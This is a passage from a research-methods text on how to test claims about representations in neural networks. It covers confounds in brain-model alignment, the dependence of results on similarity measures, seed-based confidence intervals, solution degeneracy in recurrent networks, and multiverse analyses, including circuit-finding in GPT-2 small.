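In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who read or listened to text. The best models explained nearly all the explainable variation in some datasets. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well, which the researchers took as a sign that the architecture itself might make a model's activity resemble the brain's.

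Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* and found simpler explanations. In the dataset they studied most closely, people read short passages in a scanner. The earlier analysis had randomly assigned sentences to training and test sets, so most test sentences had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and brain scans taken close together resemble each other anyway. A feature that contained no language, only which sentences were close together in time, predicted the scans better than the language models did and accounted for most of what the models had explained.

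They then kept neighbouring sentences together when dividing the data. Under these stricter splits, untrained models explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and position in the passage explained. An untrained transformer can easily carry this information because it receives a code for each word's place in the text. For trained models, length, position and static word vectors explained most of the score, and word senses and sentence structure added a little.

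Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2025) extended the criticism in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains Emerge From Fragile Methods and Overlooked Confounds*. They found that simple variables, especially position and the rate at which words arrived, were competitive with trained models and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. The scores of untrained models therefore give little support to the idea that transformers are brain-like by design.

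Later work includes such baselines in the study design. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) covers Mandarin, English and French. It tests whether a language model's context-dependent activity explains much that context-free word vectors can't, especially in brain regions that should process context. It also checks whether dimensionality and the brain score rise and fall together across layers, as they should if dimensionality caused the score.

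Random splits can let a regression predict test data from nearby training data, in space as well as time. Nayebi and colleagues divided the arena into 400 squares, smoothed the neurons' firing maps, fitted the regression on a random fifth of the squares and tested it on the rest. Away from the walls, a test square has eight neighbours, so the chance that at least one of them was in the training set is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A regression with enough smooth patterns could predict many of the test squares from their neighbours. Smoothness alone was evidently not enough, since a control built directly from place-cell activity explained only about half of the explainable variation. Testing on whole regions left out of the training set would show how much the neighbouring squares helped.

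### When the measure picks the winner

Even with a sound split, researchers have to choose a similarity measure. In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) found that changing the measure changed which layer best matched which brain area and how the networks ranked. A researcher who reports only one measure may therefore report a best match that would not hold under another.

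*Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) applied both regression and RSA to brain scans of people listening to 165 short sounds. Both methods matched later network stages to areas beyond the primary auditory cortex, and both gave the highest overall score to the same network, which had learned three tasks at once. But they agreed only loosely on the best stage for each area, with one method's best stages explaining 21% of the variation in the other's. Noise can't account for the disagreement, because each method gave nearly the same answers in two separate groups of listeners. The broad ordering of stages is therefore safer to report than a match between one stage and one area.

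The amount of data used to fit the regression can also change how networks rank. In the formula from Canatar and colleagues, directions with small eigenvalues contribute little until the regression is fitted to many stimuli. One network can therefore rank first with a few hundred images and another with a few thousand.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) directly adjusted artificial data to raise its similarity to neural recordings. Data with high scores could still lack task information that the neurons carried, especially when similarity was scored by centred kernel alignment, a measure related to RSA, or by some forms of regression. The researchers found no threshold that marked a good score across measures and datasets, so a score of 0.8 may be good for one measure or dataset but not for another.

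In 2023, Han, Poggio and Cheung tested whether the usual comparison methods could identify the correct network when it was among the candidates. They used the activity of a known network in place of brain recordings. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the results were poor. If these methods struggle to identify the correct network in a simulation, without the complications of a real experiment, then a model's narrow lead in a comparison with the brain is weak evidence for its architecture or loss.

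### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

Researchers also compare networks with brains by looking in the networks for types of cell known from brains. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for them in networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. These networks receive no information about movement and never have to output a position. The researchers showed them views of a virtual laboratory from 289 places, facing 24 directions at each.

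After training on object recognition, many hidden units met the criteria used to identify place cells, head-direction cells (which fire when an animal faces a particular way) and border cells (which fire near walls). Linear readouts also recovered position, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Untrained networks contained such units too, and readouts from them did much better than guessing. The spatial information was already in the images, because neighbouring places look similar, so training had not created it.

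Luo and colleagues then removed the units that looked most like spatial cells and fitted new readouts to the rest. Removing them did about as little damage as removing the same number at random. They concluded that spatial cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no special role, and that the search for them "should be relegated to history".

*eLife* called the findings of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* important but the evidence incomplete. In the published reviews, one reviewer pointed out that spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on images would have no information to use. Another asked about grid cells, which the study had not looked for. The third noted that most of the spatial units also depended on the direction of view, unlike many cells in the brain, and that the place units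 were more weakly tuned than real place cells. This reviewer accepted the networks as a null model but wanted a measurement showing that real cells are no more spatial than the model's units.

Luo and colleagues replied that they had never meant the networks as a model of the brain. They described the study as a warning that anyone announcing a new cell type should first rule out simpler systems. They also planned to vary the surroundings and blur the images to resemble a rodent's eyesight. The results for untrained networks support the warning, but the stronger claim about brains needs the comparison that the third reviewer requested.

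The removal test also can't show that spatial units are unnecessary for navigation, because these networks don't navigate. It fits a new readout after each removal, which tests whether the remaining units contain the same information. Nayebi and colleagues ran a more relevant test on networks that did track position. Silencing the grid-like units, more than a fifth of a layer, lowered performance by at most 4%, and silencing the same number of irregular units had a similar effect. This supports part of Luo and colleagues' argument, at least for artificial networks.

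### What survives the stricter tests

The best defence of brain comparisons is that training often improves the match in specific ways. When Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within their networks in the hearing study, the correspondence between network stages and brain areas disappeared, so the architecture alone had not produced it. Canatar and colleagues found that trained vision networks predicted IT cortex clearly better than untrained ones, but the difference was small in the primary visual cortex, an early stage that responds to simple features such as edges.

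Tuckute and colleagues also found that the training task affected how well a network predicted brain responses. They trained the same architectures on the same recordings and changed only the labels, so that a network learned to identify the word, the speaker or the background sound. Networks trained on words or speakers generally best predicted the part of the brain's response that is selective for speech. Networks trained on background sounds, which included many kinds of music, best predicted the parts selective for music and pitch.

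This is the control that the grid-cell papers lacked, and it answers part of the argument about losses and solutions. A match can't identify the brain's loss, but a controlled comparison can show that training on one task brings a network closer to the brain than training on another. However, a task's name doesn't reliably indicate which brain responses a network trained on it will predict well. Networks trained to classify musical genres, on a different set of recordings, predicted the music-selective response less well than those trained on background sounds. None of the networks came close to the noise ceiling.

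Experimenters have also tested predictions from some models. *Neural encoding of auditory processing in schizophrenia* describes how researchers used a GPT-based model to choose new sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the brain's language network. The sentences had the predicted effects. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a vision network to design images that drove neurons in a macaque's visual cortex beyond their usual range. A regression that had only exploited neighbouring stimuli would probably fail at this.

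Such experiments show that a model predicts brain activity well enough to control it, which matters for applications such as brain stimulation. As with circuits, this control doesn't rule out other explanations, so the brain may still compute its responses differently from the model. Schaeffer and colleagues would hold trained networks to the standard set by the older, hand-built models of grid cells. Researchers used the wiring of those models to predict that two grid cells would keep the same relationship in every environment and behavioural state, and later recordings confirmed this, even in sleeping animals.

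## Repeat the result across seeds, settings and analyses

The fixed relationship between two grid cells is good evidence of a mechanism because it holds under such different conditions. Researchers can test a claim about a trained network similarly, by changing whatever the claim implies should not matter. If the claim is that training gave a particular kind of carpet network a representation of area, a new seed should make no difference. If the claim is that any network that prices carpet will form this representation, another optimizer, a wider hidden layer or a bill in a different format should make no difference either.

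### How much a few seeds establish

Suppose a researcher trains the carpet network from three seeds and one of the networks develops an area unit. This result barely narrows down the success rate across all possible seeds, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 91%. Three runs would produce at least one success about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.8%, and at most one success about 2.5% of the time if it were 91%.

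| Successes | Runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1% to 91% |
| 3 | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% to 17% |
| 1 | 1,086 | 0.002% to 0.5% |

Three successes in three runs are compatible with a representation that appears in fewer than half of runs. If every run succeeds, it takes at least six runs to put the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate above one half, and about 35 to put it at 90%.

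The interval assumes that the runs are independent and that the researcher chose the settings for each run in the same way. The last row comes from the dense search by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which one of 1,086 networks developed convincing grids. Across the mix of settings they tried, the success rate is probably below 0.5%. But at the setting that worked, one of three seeds succeeded, so the rate there could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

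Runs that share a seed also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Dhiman compared the fly's wiring with five shuffled versions under three seeds, which gives 15 comparisons but only three independent sets of starting weights.

Researchers should also state what their seeds control, because a seed may set the network's starting weights, set the probe's starting weights, or select the test examples. Refitting a probe five times to one network measures how much the probe varies, but provides no evidence about whether another network would contain the representation.

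### What the success rate of a sweep means

A sweep's success rate depends on which settings the researcher tries, so it does not measure the probability that the task produces the representation. Suppose the carpet network forms an area unit whenever the penalty on large weights is between 0.01 and 0.1. One researcher tries penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and succeeds in two cases out of four. Another tries eleven evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and succeeds once. A third tries ten values from 0.01 to 0.1 and succeeds every time. Their success rates are 50%, 9% and 100%, although the same range of penalties works in all three sweeps.

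Training more networks would not make these rates agree, because there is no independent standard for how often each penalty should occur in a sweep. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by reporting a rate for each setting. In the grid-cell sweep, for example, the difference between target formats is more informative than the overall rate of 10%.

As in the dispute over grid cells, finding a pattern in only a small share of runs counts against a general claim that it emerges, but doesn't refute a claim that states the conditions required. A result that depends on particular settings is also weaker when researchers' only reason to prefer those settings is that they produce the pattern, or when making the model more realistic removes it.

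If the result changes between seeds with the same settings, the researcher has not yet identified the conditions that produce it, so the claim has to be about how often the representation appears. If the result changes when only the analysis changes, the disagreement is about what counts as evidence, because the network is the same.

### Networks that solve one task in different ways

Recurrent networks that perform equally well can differ greatly inside. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. Some differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks on inputs outside the range used in training.

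Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, also describe very different solutions among networks with similar performance. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks and measured the variation in behaviour, in activity over time and in the weights. Each needs its own measurement because networks can differ in one but not another. For example, exchanging two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

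Some features of a solution may recur across training runs while others vary. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), the units behind the slow theta rhythm were relatively independent of the others in most runs, but the relations among the units behind the faster rhythms varied. The repeated runs therefore support a claim about the relative independence of the theta units, but not a claim that the networks learn the same complete mechanism.

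Even perfect agreement across seeds doesn't show that a task requires a representation, because the training algorithm may favour one solution among many. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers looked for other solutions by training networks one after another and penalising each new one for activity that a linear map could match to the activity of earlier networks. Standard networks tended to hold information in stable or slowly changing states, while the alternatives held it in continually changing patterns and sometimes did better under difficult, unfamiliar conditions.

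Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, worked out what controls the choice in a very simple memory task. The network receives a brief pulse of size z and has to output z after a delay τ. Its activity x follows

dx/dt = −x + Wx

where W is the table of recurrent weights. With no recurrent weights, activity fades, and after three units of time only e⁻³, or 5%, remains.

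If the penalty is on large weights, the best solution for all but short delays is a single self-sustaining pattern of activity that holds the value until the readout. Ordinary training also finds this kind of solution. If the penalty is on activity, the best solutions resemble a chain of patterns, along which the signal starts small and grows to full size only around the time of the readout. With N units, the total activity penalty can't fall below about τ/N, so larger networks can store the value with less activity. But the chain also amplifies noise, so requiring robustness to noise limits how far a network can reduce its activity this way.

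A researcher who used only ordinary training could run a hundred seeds, find the self-sustaining pattern every time, and wrongly conclude that memory requires it. Varying the penalties on weights, activity and noise would reveal other mechanisms. These settings also affect what a readout can find. In the networks with low activity, the patterns that varied most were not those that most influenced the output, so studying only the patterns that varied most would miss much of the mechanism.

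### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

Researchers can also keep the data or the trained network fixed and vary the analysis. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed running an analysis on every version of a dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2020, had already made a similar proposal, which also covers other analytic choices and includes a joint statistical test. They call one complete set of choices a specification, and their method has three steps:

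1. List the choices and the reasonable options for each, then form all the combinations and remove any that are invalid or redundant.
2. Run every specification, or a random sample if there are too many, and plot the results from lowest to highest. Below each result, mark the choices that produced it. This plot is the specification curve.
3. Run the same specifications on many datasets in which the effect cannot exist, and check how often they produce a curve as extreme as the real one.

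Simonsohn and colleagues applied this to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names cause more deaths. Varying five choices, such as which storms to exclude as outliers, gave 1,728 specifications. The estimated effect had the predicted direction in 1,704 of them but was statistically significant in only 37. They shuffled the names among the storms 500 times. In 425 of the shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, which gives p = 0.85. The consistency in direction was also unremarkable (p = 0.16), because different specifications tend to give estimates in the same direction when applied to the same data. By contrast, the finding that employers call back applicants with distinctively Black names less often was significant in 85 of 90 specifications (p < 0.002).

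Choosing which options to include in a multiverse analysis is itself a researcher degree of freedom. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when a choice between options is truly arbitrary. Building on their work, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, distinguish options that a researcher could defend individually from options that are equivalent, for example because they measure the same thing equally well. A multiverse meant to explain why published results disagree can include every option that researchers defend, but one meant to test a particular claim may need to include only equivalent options.

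In an invented example, a researcher claims that training the carpet network made area easier to read out. Rooms measure 1 to 7 metres on each side. The researcher considers two architectures (16 or 64 units per layer), two layers, two probes and two scores, giving 16 specifications. The scores are R² and the share of rooms whose predicted area is within half a square metre of the truth. Each number in the table is the trained network's score minus the typical score of an untrained one, in percentage points. The researcher decided beforehand to count a difference of at least 5 as a success.

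| Architecture and layer | Linear probe, R² | Linear probe, share within 0.5 m² | Nonlinear probe, R² | Nonlinear probe, share within 0.5 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units, layer 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 16 units, layer 2 | 6 | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 units, layer 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 64 units, layer 2 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 2 |

Only 4 of the 16 specifications succeed, and the median difference is 1.5 points. But all four use a linear probe on layer 2, which succeeds with both architectures and both scores. The nonlinear probe can multiply width by length itself, so it does well even on untrained networks, and training can improve its results only slightly. Using it to find area is defensible, but it is a poor test of whether training made area easier to read out. The table therefore supports the narrower claim that training makes area linearly readable from the second layer.

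The researcher arrived at that claim after seeing the table, so confirming it requires new networks. The joint test can still use all 16 specifications. For this test, the researcher replaces the trained networks with fresh untrained ones, repeats the analysis, and counts the successes. If 2 of 100 such replacements produce at least four successes, p is (1 + 2)/101, or about 0.03.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

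A multiverse contains the choices that one group of researchers thought of. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) studied the choices that different groups make. They gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people making decisions under risk, and asked them whether the scans supported nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

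For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five the share ranged from 21.4% to 37.1%. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, and the maximum possible is 50%. Researchers in the field bet on the outcome in prediction markets, and their average forecast was that 60% to 69% of teams would report a significant result for a given hypothesis, but the true average was below a third.

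The teams' brain maps agreed more than their conclusions. Before the teams applied a significance threshold, the average correlation between maps in the largest group of similar teams was between 0.44 and 0.85, depending on the hypothesis. Pooling all the maps gave support for four hypotheses, although only one had support from most of the teams. Two slightly different maps can lead to opposite conclusions when the answer must be yes or no. But thresholds don't fully explain the disagreement, because the conclusions still varied about as much when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one definition of each region to every map.

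Some of the variation also came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to most of the others, and four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of possible gains from general activity during the task. Differences between teams in a many-team study can therefore reflect competence as well as reasonable disagreement. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* examined 38 analyses of brain recordings made with near-infrared light and found at least 80% agreement on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people.

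Researchers who study networks should publish the underlying grid scores, probe scores or patching effects as well as the number of units that passed a threshold, so that others can apply a different threshold.

### A multiverse of circuits

Multiverse analyses have begun to include machine learning. In computational social science, *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) treats the learning algorithm as one of the choices that make up its 960 combinations. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied the method to interpretability, using the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small.

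Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation, the faithfulness metric and the threshold for accepting a circuit, which gave 18,480 specifications. Every run with one of the search objectives crashed, leaving 15,840. In just over half of these, no circuit met the threshold. A fixed program turned each of the other 7,561 results into a short statement about which layers are responsible for the behaviour and how widely it is distributed.

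Two specifications chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the behaviour comes from a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) was that it comes from a small circuit mainly in late layers. Standardising the metric would have reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, and standardising any other single choice would have reduced it less. The seed, which in this study selects the test prompts, had little effect.

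Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges led to the same statement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs disagreed about the layers, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The search methods therefore do better than chance, but a reader still couldn't rely on one circuit to locate the behaviour.

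Even 27.1% may overstate the disagreement among good explanations. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the correct name barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Most researchers would discard such circuits before interpreting them. The study also covers only one model and one task.

Mahale registered the plan before the main runs and drafted an abstract for either outcome, but one registered comparison was still misleading. Random circuits looked more stable than discovered ones when circuits of all sizes were pooled, but less stable when circuits of equal size were compared. Registration stopped Mahale from quietly replacing the pooled comparison, and the paper reports both results and explains the problem with the pooled one.

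Registering a single analysis also does not show whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of specifications, and Short and colleagues recommend recording how the researchers chose them.

### A procedure, from cheap to expensive

A useful registration for the carpet network could be very short. The researcher might plan to train 20 new networks and count each as a success if a linear probe on its second layer beats the 95th percentile of 100 untrained networks by at least 0.03 in R². If 15 or more succeed, the representation appears in most runs, because the 95% interval for the success rate lies entirely above one half. If 5 or fewer succeed, it does not appear in most runs. If 6 to 14 succeed, the result is unclear.

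The full procedure runs roughly from the cheapest step to the most expensive, for a network small enough to retrain:

1. Write down the claim and the comparison that could defeat it. This tests none of the five claims, but it determines which of the later steps are necessary. Exploratory work may skip it if the researchers label the results as exploratory.
2. Compute the floor and, where possible, the ceiling. This tests whether the quantity is decodable beyond what simple information about the input reveals. Exploratory work can make do with one rough floor, but should not leave it out, because it requires only inputs and labels.
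3. Run the whole analysis on null networks, to test whether the representation is learned. An exploratory study can use five untrained networks to weed out bad ideas. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20.
4. Train the network again from new seeds. This tests the most basic part of the claim that the result is general. Exploratory work may study a single network if its conclusions concern only that network.
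5. Change the target's format, the task and the architecture, preferably one at a time. The first two changes test whether the representation is due to the task, and all of them test whether it is general. Exploratory work may skip this step, but then it should not name the task as the cause.
6. Intervene on the representation and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions. This tests whether the network uses it. Exploratory work may skip this if it avoids phrases such as "the network relies on". In a large language model, an intervention costs far less than another training run, so it should come before steps 4 and 5.
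7. Repeat the final analysis once on untouched data and, if possible, on newly trained networks. This tests again whichever claims the researchers registered, now without the benefit of choices made after seeing the results. Exploratory work may stop before this point, and a study that presents its result as confirmed may not.
8. Publish the failed runs, the abandoned settings and the predictions that turned out wrong. This bears mostly on whether the result is general, and it costs little if the researchers kept records from the start. Exploratory work should do it too, since a reader who sees only the successful network cannot tell whether it was one of three or one of a thousand.
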